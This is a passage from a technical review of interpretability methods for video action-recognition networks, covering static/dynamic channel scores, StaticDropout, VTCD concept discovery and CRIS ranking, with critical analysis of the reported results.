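A channel has a high static score if shuffling each video's frames hardly changes how the channel ranks the videos, and a high dynamic score if giving the videos new colours and textures hardly changes that ranking.

Kowal and colleagues set a threshold of 0.5 for both scores, halfway between no correlation and a perfect one. They call a channel static if only its static score exceeds the threshold, dynamic if only its dynamic score does, joint if both do, and residual if neither does. Three invented channels show how this works.

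| What the channel responds to | Static score | Dynamic score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green grass | 0.9 | 0.3 | Static |
| Movement to the left | 0.2 | 0.7 | Dynamic |
| The outline of a ball | 0.8 | 0.6 | Joint |

Shuffling a video's frames removes leftward movement but leaves the grass green. Changing the style alters the color of the grass but preserves the movement. The outline of the ball stays largely intact in both cases.

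A separate formula describes a whole layer of $N$ channels. It includes pairs of identical videos as a baseline:

$$N_F = N \cdot \frac{e^{S_F}}{e^{S_{\text{static}}} + e^{S_{\text{dynamic}}} + e^{S_{\text{identical}}}}.$$

$S_F$ summarises the channels' scores for the factor $F$. The published formula adds the scores, but Kowal and colleagues state that $S_{\text{identical}}$ is always 1, which is true only if the scores are averaged. For the three invented channels, the average static score is 0.63 and the average dynamic score is 0.53, so the layer counts as 30% static and 27% dynamic, and the remaining 43% is assigned to the baseline.

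These percentages are not the share of channels in each class, although the papers describe them as numbers of channels. If the average scores lie between 0 and 1, the static and dynamic percentages can only range from about 16% to 42%. A layer that is 38% static and 21% dynamic is therefore nearly as static as the formula allows.

### Which architectures carry dynamic information

Kowal and colleagues first compared models trained on Kinetics, using stylised clips from ActivityNet, a smaller collection with similar actions. In every model that processes video in a single stream, all layers were more static than dynamic. This includes I3D and SlowOnly, whose filters span several frames and could therefore detect movement. Their dynamic percentages were close to that of C2D, whose filters each cover only one frame. Being able to combine frames evidently doesn't make a network learn much from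 their order.

SlowFast did better. It has a slow branch that receives few frames and a fast branch that receives many, with connections that pass features from the fast branch to the slow one. The fast branch contained a substantial number of purely dynamic channels, and through the connections it raised the dynamic percentage of the slow branch by 3.3 points as early as the second of five stages. SlowOnly and FastOnly each use one of these branches alone, and the fast branch carried more dynamic information in SlowFast than in FastOnly. Kowal and colleagues also tested two transformers, MViT and TimeSformer. Both became more dynamic up to about the middle layers and then levelled off, and their channels were mainly static and joint throughout.

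Model size doesn't explain these differences. FastOnly, the most dynamic single-stream model, has 0.6 million parameters, while TimeSformer has 121.6 million. The number of frames doesn't explain them either, at least within one design. Kowal reports in his dissertation that varying the number between 4 and 64 in FastOnly made no noticeable difference to the balance between static and dynamic information. Chung and colleagues had also found that training with more frames hardly reduced a network's dependence on the background.

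Kowal and colleagues also used the measurement to improve a model that outlines the main object in a video. Such models receive an ordinary frame and a map of the movement between frames, and combine the two in several layers. One of them, RTNet, relied heavily on static information. Kowal and colleagues suspected its rule for combining the two inputs, which forces their weights to add up to one, and replaced it with the less restrictive rule from MATNet, a more dynamic model. They tested the result on MoCA, a set of videos of camouflaged animals that are hard to see unless they move. The overlap between predicted and true outlines rose from 60.7% to 70.3%. Some of this gain may come from retraining, since their retrained MATNet also scored higher than the published one (68.5% against 64.2%). In a cleaner comparison, they trained MATNet with each rule, and it scored 67.3% with the less restrictive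 rule and 64.4% with the other.

### What the training data contribute

Diving48 and Something-Something-v2 (SSv2) have a reputation for requiring a model to recognise movement. Diving48 is the collection of competitive dives with little scene bias. SSv2 shows people handling over 30,000 objects in 174 classes of action. Its class names leave out the object, as in "moving something from left to right" and "moving something from right to left". A single frame would look much the same for these two classes.

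Kowal and colleagues measured the last layer of SlowOnly and FastOnly after training on each dataset.

| Training data | SlowOnly, static | SlowOnly, dynamic | FastOnly, static | FastOnly, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics | 38.4% | 21.4% | 30.9% | 27.3% |
| Diving48 | 34.0% | 23.1% | 27.3% | 23.8% |
| SSv2 | 32.6% | 23.6% | 23.0% | 28.5% |

They conclude that Diving48 is less dynamic than researchers had assumed, and that SSv2 is a better test of whether a model can use dynamic information. But the SlowOnly results in the table give little reason to prefer SSv2, because its dynamic percentage is only half a point higher than Diving48's. The difference was 5.1 points in the conference paper, which reported 28.2% for SlowOnly on SSv2 and the same figures as here for the other two datasets.

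Solving the layer formula for the average scores makes the differences clearer. SlowOnly's average dynamic score is almost the same for all three datasets, at 0.37 or 0.38, while its average static score falls from 0.95 on Kinetics to 0.77 on Diving48 and 0.70 on SSv2. The choice of data therefore changed how much SlowOnly's features depend on the order of frames, but not how well they withstand a change of style. FastOnly's static score falls further, from 0.70 on Kinetics to 0.42 on Diving48 and 0.25 on SSv2. Its dynamic score is also lower on SSv2 than on Kinetics, at 0.47 against 0.57, so its dynamic percentage is higher on SSv2 only because its static score fell so much.

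Kowal and colleagues measured the Kinetics models on stylised ActivityNet clips and each of the other models on stylised clips from its own dataset. A difference between two rows could therefore come from the test videos as well as from what the models learned.

A simpler experiment by Kowal and colleagues avoids this problem. They trained and tested both networks on clips with shuffled frames, and compared their accuracy with that of normally trained networks. The networks kept much of their accuracy on Kinetics and Diving48 but lost considerably more on SSv2. This is better evidence for the ranking of the datasets than the percentages, because it directly tests whether a model needs frame order to predict the labels.

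The result for Diving48 is consistent with its low scene bias, because static information includes the diver's posture as well as the scene. A shuffled clip still contains every posture, and a tucked or straight body may narrow down the type of dive even when the order is lost. Diving48 also produced a notable number of residual channels, which neither score accounts for, and it is not yet known what those channels respond to.

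To see when these differences arise, Kowal and colleagues repeated the measurement during training. In I3D and SlowFast, the static and dynamic percentages had largely settled by the halfway point on all three datasets. On SSv2, both branches of SlowFast quickly became more dynamic than static. The main exception was one layer of a MATNet trained on two combined datasets, which alternated between static and dynamic before ending up static.

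The shuffled-frame experiment is the most useful of these results for a developer choosing training data, and it is easy to repeat. If a model trained on shuffled clips does nearly as well as one trained on normal clips, predicting the labels doesn't require much dynamic information, so training does little to make the model learn it. Since the balance between static and dynamic information settles early, a developer could also compare candidate datasets after half the usual training and drop the unsuitable ones. Architecture limits how far the choice of data can shift this balance. SlowOnly remained more static than dynamic on all three datasets, while FastOnly became more dynamic than static on SSv2.

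### Removing static and dynamic channels

A correlation shows that a channel contains information, but not that the model uses it. Kowal makes this distinction in his dissertation and notes that later layers might not use one of the two kinds of information in a joint channel. To test whether models use the information, he and his colleagues set whole channels of trained models to zero.

In a SlowFast network trained on SSv2, they ranked the channels of the final layer by static score and by dynamic score. Removing the top 70% by dynamic score lowered accuracy by 5% more than removing the top 70% by static score. This fits the other findings, since SSv2 requires dynamic information and the fast branch supplies it. The difference is small for such a large cut, but the two selections must share at least 40% of the layer's channels, so the experiment probably understates the difference between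 purely static and purely dynamic channels.

They ran the same test on MATNet with the camouflaged animals. In each layer tested, removing the dominant kind of channel lowered the score most. In one mostly static layer, the score fell to zero after they removed the most static 40% of channels. So the model needed static information even for animals that are nearly invisible when they stand still.

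The comparison with random channels is weaker for MATNet than for SlowFast. Random removal in the middle layers sometimes took out channels that were vital for other reasons, so Kowal and colleagues drew the "random" channels only from those with low scores for the layer's dominant factor. This made it easier for targeted removal to look more damaging than random removal.

Removing channels gives static and dynamic information each an importance score, but it doesn't show whether the model is wrong to rely on either. If removing static channels lowers accuracy, the model may have relied on a misleading cue, such as a lawn, or on good evidence, such as a diver's posture in a video of a dive.

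### StaticDropout, step by step

Ordinary dropout switches off random features during training so that a network doesn't depend too much on any one of them. StaticDropout makes static channels more likely to be switched off, which should make the network rely more on dynamic information. It works on the last layer before the classifier.

1. Take a training clip and make a copy with its frames in random order.
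2. Pass both versions through the network and calculate each channel's static score $S_i$, the correlation between its values for the normal and shuffled versions.
3. Turn the scores of all $C$ channels into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_{k=1}^{C} e^{S_k}}.$$

4. Draw channels with these probabilities until they make up the chosen share $r$ of the layer, and switch them off. Kowal and colleagues tried rates of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.
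5. Continue training, and recalculate the scores every 30 iterations, because the channels change as the network learns.
6. At the end, train briefly with all channels switched on and a very low learning rate. This took two epochs (passes through the training data) after 30 on SSv2, and five after 100 on Diving48.

The formula favours static channels only mildly. With the invented scores above, each draw would have a 42% chance of picking the grass channel, 38% for the ball channel and 21% for the movement channel. A channel with a static score of 1 is only 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as one with a score of 0. The method also doesn't use the dynamic score, so it switches off a joint channel about as often as a purely static one. This removes any dynamic information the joint channel carries.

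Kowal and colleagues trained SlowOnly networks with 18 and 50 layers on SSv2 and Diving48. On both datasets, StaticDropout increased the number of dynamic channels relative to static ones. It also made the networks worse at classifying shuffled clips relative to normal ones, as intended. Higher dropout rates mostly left fewer joint channels, although the 18-layer network on Diving48 deviated slightly. The accuracy results, however, come from SSv2 and a variant of it, not from Diving48.

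That variant, SomethingElse, divides the same videos differently into training and test clips, so that the objects that appear with an action in training never appear with it in testing. If a model has learned to recognise "dropping something" by a particular cup, the cup won't help it in the test. The table gives the results for the 50-layer network, with the share of dynamic channels in its last layer.

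| Training | SSv2 accuracy | SSv2 dynamic channels | SomethingElse accuracy | SomethingElse dynamic channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 54.18% | 10.7% | 49.43% | 4.6% |
| Ordinary dropout, rate 0.5 | 54.55% | 18.2% | 49.79% | 17.5% |
| StaticDropout, rate 0.1 | 55.19% | 56.9% | 50.38% | 34.2% |
| StaticDropout, rate 0.3 | 54.55% | 53.6% | 51.16% | 45.1% |
| StaticDropout, rate 0.5 | 54.01% | 80.0% | 50.06% | 51.4% |

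StaticDropout changes the channels much more than it changes accuracy. On SSv2, a rate of 0.5 raised the share of dynamic channels from 10.7% to 80.0%, yet the network was slightly less accurate than one trained without dropout. Only the lowest rate beat ordinary dropout there, by 0.64 points. On SomethingElse, all three rates beat both ordinary dropout and no dropout, and the best was 1.37 points ahead of ordinary dropout. The larger benefit on SomethingElse makes sense because the object is no longer a reliable cue there. But each figure is a single result, reported without the variation between training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

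Kowal and colleagues take the results to mean that a network should learn a balance of static and dynamic information, not as much dynamic information as possible. They also say that changing the dropout rate can adjust this balance. The table supports this only roughly, since on SSv2 the share of dynamic channels was lower at a rate of 0.3 than at 0.1.

On SomethingElse, StaticDropout at a rate of 0.3 raised average accuracy on the 50 rarest classes by 4.4 points compared with ordinary dropout, but lowered it by 0.3 points on the 50 most common. On the five most common classes, accuracy fell by 1.1 points. Rare classes may benefit more because their few training clips show few different objects, so a network can more easily learn to predict the action from one of those objects.

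SomethingElse is the most informative test for spurious concepts. The drop in accuracy on shuffled clips confirms that the networks depend more on frame order, but that result follows fairly directly from the design of StaticDropout, which selects channels by their reaction to shuffling. An improvement on SomethingElse's unfamiliar combinations of object and action follows less directly.

### Shape, skewed features and two fixed concepts

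The method can't fully separate static from dynamic information, because shape belongs to both. A photograph shows an object's outline, and motion reveals the outline even if the object is camouflaged in every frame. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge this problem but argue that changing the style still removes enough of the appearance to make the comparison useful.

Shape is a bigger problem for the dynamic score than for the static one. Redrawing a video in another style keeps the outlines of things that don't move, such as goalposts or a parked bicycle, so a channel that responds to these outlines can have a high dynamic score without using more than one frame. This may be why C2D, whose filters cover single frames, scored about as dynamic as I3D. The label "dynamic" for an individual channel is more reliable, because the channel must also have a low static score, meaning that shuffling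 the frames changes its response. A channel that responds to a spurious cue with a distinctive outline, such as a cycling helmet, would probably be labeled joint.

Another assumption concerns the statistics. Kowal and colleagues use the correlation as a stand-in for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. They justify this by assuming that the two values of a channel jointly follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve in two dimensions. For such values with correlation $\rho$, the mutual information is

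$$I = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-\rho^2).$$

Many channels in these networks can't take negative values, and some are close to zero for most videos and high for a few. The values of such channels are far from a bell curve, and a few videos can determine the correlation. A correlation also detects only linear relationships, so a channel could carry static information that the score misses. Even under the Gaussian assumption, information isn't proportional to correlation, since a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to about 0.14 nats (a unit of information) and one of 0.9 to about 0.83. The conclusions about architecture don't depend much on the exact threshold, though. When Kowal and colleagues raised it as far as 0.8, the fast branch of SlowFast still had many dynamic channels, although all models had more residual ones.

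The distinction between static and dynamic also depends on how one removes the movement. A shuffled clip keeps every posture, so StaticDropout discourages channels that collect evidence from many frames regardless of order. The frozen clips that Fioresi and colleagues use in ALBAR contain only one posture, so ALBAR doesn't directly penalise such channels, although it also discourages the network from recognising an action by a single posture. StaticDropout acts on chosen channels, while ALBAR acts on the final prediction. Their results come from different datasets, so the figures don't show which works better.

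*Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (2025) proposes separating the two kinds of information more cleanly by extracting dynamic features that are statistically independent of the static ones. It notes that several earlier studies had separated the two without aiming to reduce static bias. StaticDropout was meant to reduce static bias, but it switches off entire joint channels instead of separating the static and dynamic information in them.

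For debugging, the most serious limitation is that the method distinguishes only two concepts, both fixed in advance. "Static" covers the lawn, the jersey, the ball and the posture of the person throwing it. A developer can't determine from a high static score which of these the model relies on. StaticDropout suppresses them all in the same way, including those that are legitimate evidence, and nobody judges the individual cues before it changes the training. Kowal mentions the restriction to one or two predefined concepts when he explains why he later developed a method that discovers concepts in a video model without being given a list.

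## Discovering and ranking concepts in video transformers

Kowal and colleagues introduced Video Transformer Concept Discovery (VTCD) in *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*. The method splits a video model's features into concepts without a predefined list. It covers the first two steps of the debugging loop, discovery and ranking, and a person then judges the concepts.

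Kowal and colleagues studied two transformers in most detail. VideoMAE learns by filling in hidden parts of videos, and they used a version further trained on the labels of SSv2, the collection of videos of people handling objects. TCOW follows a chosen object through a video, even while the object is inside a container or behind something else. It was trained on synthetic videos, which come with the exact position of every object, including hidden ones.

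### From features to tubelets and concepts

A video transformer cuts a clip into small patches, each covering part of the picture for a moment. In every attention head, each patch has a query, a key and a value, three lists of numbers that the head computes from the patch's features. The head compares the query $q_i$ of patch $i$ with the key $k_j$ of every patch $j$. The better they match, the more of patch $j$'s value goes into the output for patch $i$:

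$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{\,q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}},$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. Kowal and colleagues mainly ran VTCD on the keys, because earlier work had found that keys form the most meaningful clusters. The method treats each head of each layer separately:

1. Run 30 randomly chosen videos through the model and record the head's keys.
2. Divide each video into about 12 tubelets, which are connected regions of space and time whose patches have similar keys.
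3. Average the keys within each tubelet, which leaves one list of numbers per tubelet.
4. Group similar tubelets from all the videos. Each group is a concept.

The second step uses SLIC (Simple Linear Iterative Clustering), a method developed for dividing pictures into regions. SLIC places a number of centres in the video, assigns each patch to the closest one, moves each centre to the middle of its patches, and repeats. Its distance combines the difference in features with the distance in space and time:

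$$D^2 = d_{\text{feature}}^2 + m^2\left(\frac{d_{\text{position}}}{S}\right)^2.$$

$S$ is the initial spacing of the centres, and $m$ is the compactness setting. A small $m$ lets the tubelets follow the features closely and take irregular shapes, while a large $m$ makes them compact blocks. SLIC also removes small disconnected pieces, so a person looking at a tubelet has only one region to watch.

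If $Z$ stands for the features of a video and $\text{SLIC}(Z)$ for the masks of its regions, the tubelets are

$$T = \text{GAP}\big(\text{SLIC}(Z) \odot Z\big).$$

For each region, the mask sets everything outside the region to zero, and global average pooling (GAP) averages the result over space and time.

The image methods ACE and CRAFT divide the image itself. Kowal and colleagues instead divide the model's features, partly because a video has so many possible segments and partly because regions of similar colour may not match the distinctions the model makes. For example, a hand and the cup it is holding differ in colour, but an attention head that responds to grasping may have similar keys for both.

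To group the tubelets, Kowal and colleagues needed a different factorisation from CRAFT's, which requires features without negative values. Transformer features can be negative, so VTCD uses convex non-negative matrix factorisation. Let $X$ be a table with one column per tubelet. The method looks for two tables without negative entries, $G$ and $H$, that minimise

$$\lVert X - XGH \rVert^2.$$

The weights in each column of $G$ add up to one, so each column of $XG$ is a weighted average of tubelets. These averages are the concept centres, and they can contain negative numbers because the tubelets do. $H$ records how strongly each tubelet belongs to each concept. Kowal and colleagues print the formula with the tubelets as rows, which would average channels instead of tubelets if taken literally. The usual form of the method has the tubelets as columns. Kowal and colleagues choose the number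 of concepts, which varies between heads, with a statistic that compares how close tubelets are to their own group and to the nearest other group.

### Why masking one concept at a time fails

Masking each discovered concept in turn and recording how much accuracy falls is a good way to rank concepts in convolutional networks. In transformers, masking a single concept barely changes accuracy, because other heads often carry much the same information.

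Masking concepts one at a time can hide the importance of duplicates. In an invented model with four concepts, A1 and A2 are duplicates in different heads, and accuracy falls by 0.4 only if an investigator masks both. Masking B always lowers accuracy by 0.1, and masking N has no effect. When the concepts are masked one at a time, B scores 0.1 and the others score zero, so B ranks first, although losing both A1 and A2 would lower accuracy four times as much. If A1 and A2 both responded to the lawn in baseball videos, someone debugging the model would wrongly conclude that it doesn't rely on the lawn.

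CRIS (Concept Randomized Importance Sampling), the ranking method in VTCD, masks many randomly chosen concepts at once, across all layers and heads. It repeats this $K$ times and calculates for each concept $c_i$

$$s_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\mathbb{D}(\tilde{y}, y) - \mathbb{D}(\hat{y}_k, y)\big)\,\mathbf{1}[c_i \in C^k].$$

$\mathbb{D}$ measures performance against the correct answer $y$, $\tilde{y}$ is the model's normal prediction, and $\hat{y}_k$ is its prediction with the set $C^k$ masked. The last factor is 1 if $C^k$ contains the concept and 0 otherwise. CRIS adds up the drops in performance from every trial that masked the concept and divides by the total number of trials.

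The four concepts form six pairs. The table shows the loss for each pair and the concepts that receive it.

| Masked pair | Loss of accuracy | A1 | A2 | B | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | | |
| A1 and B | 0.1 | 0.1 | | 0.1 | |
| A1 and N | 0 | 0 | | | 0 |
| A2 and B | 0.1 | | 0.1 | 0.1 | |
| A2 and N | 0 | | 0 | | 0 |
| B and N | 0.1 | | | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sum divided by six | | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.05 | 0.017 |

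A1 and A2 now rank above B. N also has a positive score, although the model doesn't use it, because CRIS credits the whole loss from a trial to every concept masked in it. N gets 0.1 from its trial with B. More trials wouldn't correct this, because the error is systematic. When CRIS masks many concepts at once, every score includes loss caused by masking the others. The scores are therefore useful for ranking concepts, but a positive score is not evidence that the model uses a concept.

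An investigator could instead mask each concept independently with a probability of one half, and score it by how much higher the average loss is when it is masked than when it is kept. If the losses add up when several concepts are missing, A1 and A2 would score 0.2, B 0.1 and N exactly zero.

The example also shows why CRIS has to mask a large share of the concepts. Masking A1 matters only if A2 is masked too. If each trial masks a share $p$ of all concepts, A1's average effect is $0.4p$ and B's is 0.1, so A1 ranks higher only if $p$ is above a quarter. With a third copy of the same information, A1's effect would be $0.4p^2$, and $p$ would have to exceed a half. Kowal and colleagues mask what they call a high percentage of concepts. They use 4,000 trials for most models and 8,000 for TCOW, whose ranking took longer to settle.

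The main text gives accuracy as the performance measure for VideoMAE, but according to the appendix, the CRIS rankings for every model except one used the loss it was trained with. The loss is more sensitive, because accuracy on 30 videos can only change in steps of 3.3 percentage points. The loss rises when performance gets worse, so the sign in the formula has to change.

### Testing the ranking by removing concepts

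Kowal and colleagues tested the rankings with attribution curves. They removed concepts one at a time, once starting with the most important and once with the least important, and plotted the model's performance. If the ranking is good, the first curve falls quickly and the second stays high for long. The table condenses each curve into one number, presumably the area under it. The plotted VideoMAE curves are averages over ten randomly chosen SSv2 classes.

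| Concepts and ranking | TCOW, most important first (lower is better) | TCOW, least important first (higher is better) | VideoMAE, most important first | VideoMAE, least important first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops, single masking | 0.174 | 0.274 | 0.240 | 0.300 |
| Random crops, CRIS | 0.166 | 0.284 | 0.157 | 0.607 |
| Tubelets, CRIS (VTCD) | 0.102 | 0.288 | 0.094 | 0.625 |

For VideoMAE, replacing single masking with CRIS doubled the score for removing the least important concepts first, and the tubelets added little to that. The invented example predicts this, because single masking gives low scores to duplicated concepts, and removing all of them does great damage. The tubelets made more difference when the most important concepts were removed first, especially for TCOW.

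CRIS also did much better than a random order. Integrated gradients, which estimates importance from the model's sensitivity to small changes, did about as well as CRIS for TCOW but much worse for VideoMAE. The test somewhat favours CRIS because it masks concepts, which is also how CRIS ranks them. It shows that CRIS predicts the effect of masking concepts, but not that masking is the best way to define importance.

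For TCOW, Kowal and colleagues also measured how well the best concept VTCD found overlapped with the objects' true outlines, which are known. For containers the overlap was 73.8%, close to the 78.2% of the model's own trained output, and for objects that hide the target it was 69.7%, compared with 76.8%. The best concept from random crops reached 43.3% and 31.5% on these two. For the target itself, VTCD's best concept reached only 19.2%, about half of the model's 36.8%. These figures show that the features contain such concepts, but picking out the best ones required the true outlines, which someone looking for an unknown cue wouldn't have.

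### Concepts in 3D convolutional networks

*Spatial-temporal Concept based Explanation of 3D ConvNets* (Ji, Wang and Kato, 2023) extended ACE to convolutional networks whose filters span several frames. Its method, STCE, also uses SLIC, but applies it to the pixels. STCE cuts 200 videos of one class into pieces at three resolutions, passes each piece through the network with the rest of the frame filled in grey, and groups the pieces by their features at the top layer. It then ranks the groups by their TCAV scores, as ACE does.

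Ji and colleagues also removed concepts, but from the videos instead of the features. They used ten classes from a larger version of Kinetics, and also KTH, an older collection of low-resolution videos of six simple actions, such as walking and boxing, against mostly empty backgrounds. The table shows accuracy after removing five concepts per class.

| Network and dataset | Nothing removed | Five highest-ranked | Five random | Five lowest-ranked |
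|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3D, Kinetics | 79.58% | 43.54% | 45.00% | 47.71% |
| R3D, Kinetics | 75.62% | 24.38% | 28.13% | 28.13% |
| I3D, Kinetics | 85.63% | 41.88% | 43.96% | 46.25% |
| C3D, KTH (15 larger concepts) | 91.31% | 59.68% | 69.18% | 71.73% |

Ji and colleagues conclude that the method reveals which concepts the networks focus on. But on Kinetics, removing any five concepts lowered performance by at least 32 points, and removing the five highest-ranked lowered it only about four points more than removing the five lowest-ranked. The ranking therefore carries little information on Kinetics, perhaps because the TCAV score measures how often a concept helps but not how much. The difference was larger on KTH, at 12 points.

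For "bending back", the two highest-scoring concepts (0.94 and 0.89) showed body parts and the bending movement, while the two lowest (0.26 and 0.25) lay mostly in the background. This is some evidence against background bias for that class, but a score of 0.25 still means that the background concept pushed a quarter of the videos towards the label, by an unknown amount.

### What the top concepts show

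VTCD's top concepts for the SSv2 class "dropping something into something" look sensible. The most important one in VideoMAE covers the object until it falls, and then both the object and the container. The second most important covers the container without the object, so it is shaped like a ring. Kowal and colleagues suggest that these concepts help the model distinguish dropping something into a container from dropping it behind or in front of one.

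The third concept marks the same region in every video, whatever is there: the centre of the picture, according to the method's project page, *VTCD* (2024). Kowal and colleagues interpret such concepts, which occur in early layers, as a frame of reference for later processing. Someone debugging the model might also suspect a shortcut, since people who film themselves dropping something probably aim the camera at the container. The ranking can't settle which explanation is right, but retesting the model with the action moved towards the edge of the picture could.

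In TCOW, the most important concept covers the target and similar-looking objects near it in the image. The second most important concept tracks only the target and occurs four layers later. The model may therefore first pick out the objects it could confuse with the target, then separate the target from them.

A person who watches a tubelet follow a falling object will probably call the concept "dropping". But the model may only be responding to a hand in one frame and a container in another. Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich (2026), in *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test*, developed a test for this ambiguity. They made 3,000 videos of a white ball moving across a grey background. For each feature, they calculated the covariance within a video between its activation at the ball, $\psi(t)$, and a property of the motion, $\tau(t)$, such as speed:

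$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\psi(t) - \bar{\psi}\big)\big(\tau(t) - \bar{\tau}\big).$$

The ball starts at a random position in an area that extends far beyond the edges of the picture, so at every moment it is equally likely to be anywhere in view. A feature that responds only to the ball's position therefore has the same expected activation throughout the video, and its expected covariance with the motion is zero. If the average covariance differs reliably from zero, the feature must depend on more than the current frame.

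The test flagged between 28.7% and 92.1% of the last layer's channels in the video models, and none in an image model that can't compare frames. The test doesn't identify what a flagged feature represents, and these videos can only reveal features related to a ball's motion.

Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich then erased the features they had flagged as responding to motion, which they had extracted with a sparse autoencoder, and measured accuracy on SSv2. VideoMAE's accuracy fell from 62.9% to 57.2% without the flagged features and to 60.2% without features that showed no sign of responding to motion. V-JEPA 2 lost less accuracy without the flagged features, falling from 68.1% to 57.8%, than without the others, which took it to 54.0%. A model can therefore represent motion without depending on it more than on static information, even on a dataset that researchers regard as a test of motion.

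### Pruning heads for six kinds of spill

CRIS can rank whole attention heads the same way it ranks concepts. Kowal and colleagues used it to prune VideoMAE (permanently switch off some of its heads) for six SSv2 classes that involve spilling, including "spilling something onto something" and "pouring something into something until it overflows". They ranked the heads on training videos and measured accuracy on validation videos.

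| Heads removed | Accuracy on the six classes | Computation (billions of operations) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1% | 180.5 |
| Least important 33% | 41.4% | 121.5 |
| Least important 50% | 37.8% | 91.1 |

The gain of 4.3 points suggests that some of the removed heads had pushed the model towards wrong labels, since removing irrelevant heads would have left accuracy unchanged. Those heads may still be useful for other classes. VideoMAE has to distinguish 174 classes, and a head that helps it to recognise folding may mislead it when somebody spills a drink. Increasing the share of pruned heads from a third to a half lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, so the additional heads were useful on balance.

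The gain might also come at the expense of other classes. Accuracy on spill videos doesn't count the times a model wrongly labels another video as a spill. Pruning could raise this accuracy by weakening the evidence for the other 168 classes, and Kowal and colleagues give no accuracy for those. The same applies to the attribution curves, where VideoMAE's accuracy on a target class rose when they removed up to 70% of the concepts, starting with the least important. They also don't compare their pruning with removing a random third of the heads.

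In *Beyond Head Importance*, Yang, Liu and Nie (2026) provide evidence that the benefit of pruning depends on the task. They ranked the 384 heads of four video transformers by switching off a random quarter of them 3,000 times and averaging the losses over the trials that included each head. Removing the lowest-ranked quarter raised accuracy by 3.9 to 12.9 points, depending on the model, on the task used for the ranking, which had ten SSv2 actions. On a task with nine activities involving musical instruments, the change ranged from a gain of 0.8 points to a loss of 5.2. They retrained a simple classifier after each removal, so they measured the information left in the features, whereas VTCD tests the model as it is.

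None of this identifies or removes a spurious concept. Kowal and colleagues selected heads by their scores, without judging what the heads respond to, and they tested the pruned model on videos that presumably have the same correlations as the training data. A spurious concept would also rank too high to be pruned. If a model relies on the lawn to recognise baseball, masking the lawn lowers its accuracy on ordinary baseball videos, so the lawn ranks near the top. Pruning the lowest-ranked heads keeps the lawn concept and may make the model more dependent on it.

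### Reading the ranking for a suspect concept

A debugger should therefore look for spurious concepts near the top of the ranking. For a model that recognises baseball, the procedure might look like this:

1. Run VTCD on baseball videos and look at the highest-ranked concepts. Suppose that several of them, in different heads, cover the lawn.
2. Mask all the lawn concepts together, leaving everything else in place. Compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from masking other regions of about the same size. This tests whether the model uses the lawn.
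3. Repeat the test on videos in which the lawn and the label come apart, such as the violinist on the baseball field. If the model answers "playing baseball" and corrects itself when the lawn is missing, the lawn caused the mistake.
4. Mask the same concepts in videos of other sports that take place on grass, to find out which labels would suffer if one removed them.

The second step is necessary because CRIS scores each concept separately and doesn't show which concepts can replace each other. In the invented example, A1 and A2 have equal scores, but so would two unrelated concepts of equal importance. Yang and colleagues found that the effect of removing a group of heads can differ greatly from what their individual scores suggest. In V-JEPA, removing the quarter of heads with the highest individual scores lowered accuracy by 34.3 points. Removing the quarter that combine information over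 the shortest distances in the picture lowered it by 43.6 points, although many of these heads didn't rank high individually. These short-range heads pass information between neighbouring regions over several layers, so together they can connect distant parts of a video.

The third step can help identify spurious concepts by comparing their scores on two sets of videos. Masking a spurious concept lowers accuracy on ordinary videos but should raise it on videos where the cue and label disagree. A concept that ranks high on the first set and near the bottom on the second is therefore a strong candidate for removal. Kowal and colleagues didn't make this comparison, but HAT's clips of people on swapped backgrounds would suit it.

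### Small samples, hidden settings and unfamiliar inputs

With 30 videos, VTCD can easily miss a rare cue. If a cue appears in one of every hundred videos of a class, a random sample of 30 has a 74% chance of not containing it. A cue in one of every ten videos would appear in about three, which may be too few to form a separate concept. Including the model's mistakes in the sample, as CRAFT does, would help, since any video that the model mislabelled because of a cue contains that cue.

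Kowal and colleagues list the compactness setting as a limitation because a person has to choose it for each model. They used 0.01 for TCOW, 0.1 for both versions of VideoMAE and 0.15 for InternVideo, a model trained on videos and captions. A different value changes the tubelets and could split a concept or merge two. Someone who finds a suspicious concept should check whether it also appears with other settings.

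SLIC's bias toward compact regions makes it hard to find concepts that aren't confined to one place, as Kowal and colleagues acknowledge. Examples might be the shaking of a hand-held camera, the tint of artificial light or the graininess of old footage, any of which could correlate with a label in the training data. VTCD would probably split these across many tubelets, so no single concept would stand out.

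When masking a concept lowers accuracy, some of the fall may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of the concept, because the later layers have never received features with large parts set to zero. Setting a key to zero also doesn't remove its patch from attention. The key's score with every query becomes zero, which the attention formula turns into a positive weight, so the head still draws on that patch.

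Yang and colleagues reduce this problem by replacing a head's output with its average over many videos. Activation patching instead takes the replacement from a real input, copying features from one video into the model while it processes another. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) applies it to pairs of contrasting videos that a 12-layer video transformer labels identically and correctly, and finds that the model's features still differ with the action's outcome. Such experiments require access to the features of each layer, which *Prisma* (2025), an open-source toolkit, provides for image and video transformers. To test the lawn this way, a debugger would need pairs of videos that show the same throw on a lawn and somewhere else.

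## Comparing training protocols by the concepts they produce

Developers who find that their model relies on the lawn to recognise baseball can start again with a different training protocol, but they need to know which protocol would produce a model that relies on the throw instead. One way to find out is to run concept discovery on models trained with different protocols and compare the results. Kowal and colleagues did this for four video transformers, using VTCD and publicly available weights.

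| Model | Training data | Training task |
|---|---|---|
| TCOW | 4,000 synthetic videos | Follow a chosen object, even while it is hidden |
| Supervised VideoMAE | SSv2, 220,847 real videos | Label the action |
| Self-supervised VideoMAE | SSv2 | Fill in hidden parts of the video |
| InternVideo | 12 million clips and 100 million images, with text | Match videos and images to their text |

### How the overlap score finds shared concepts

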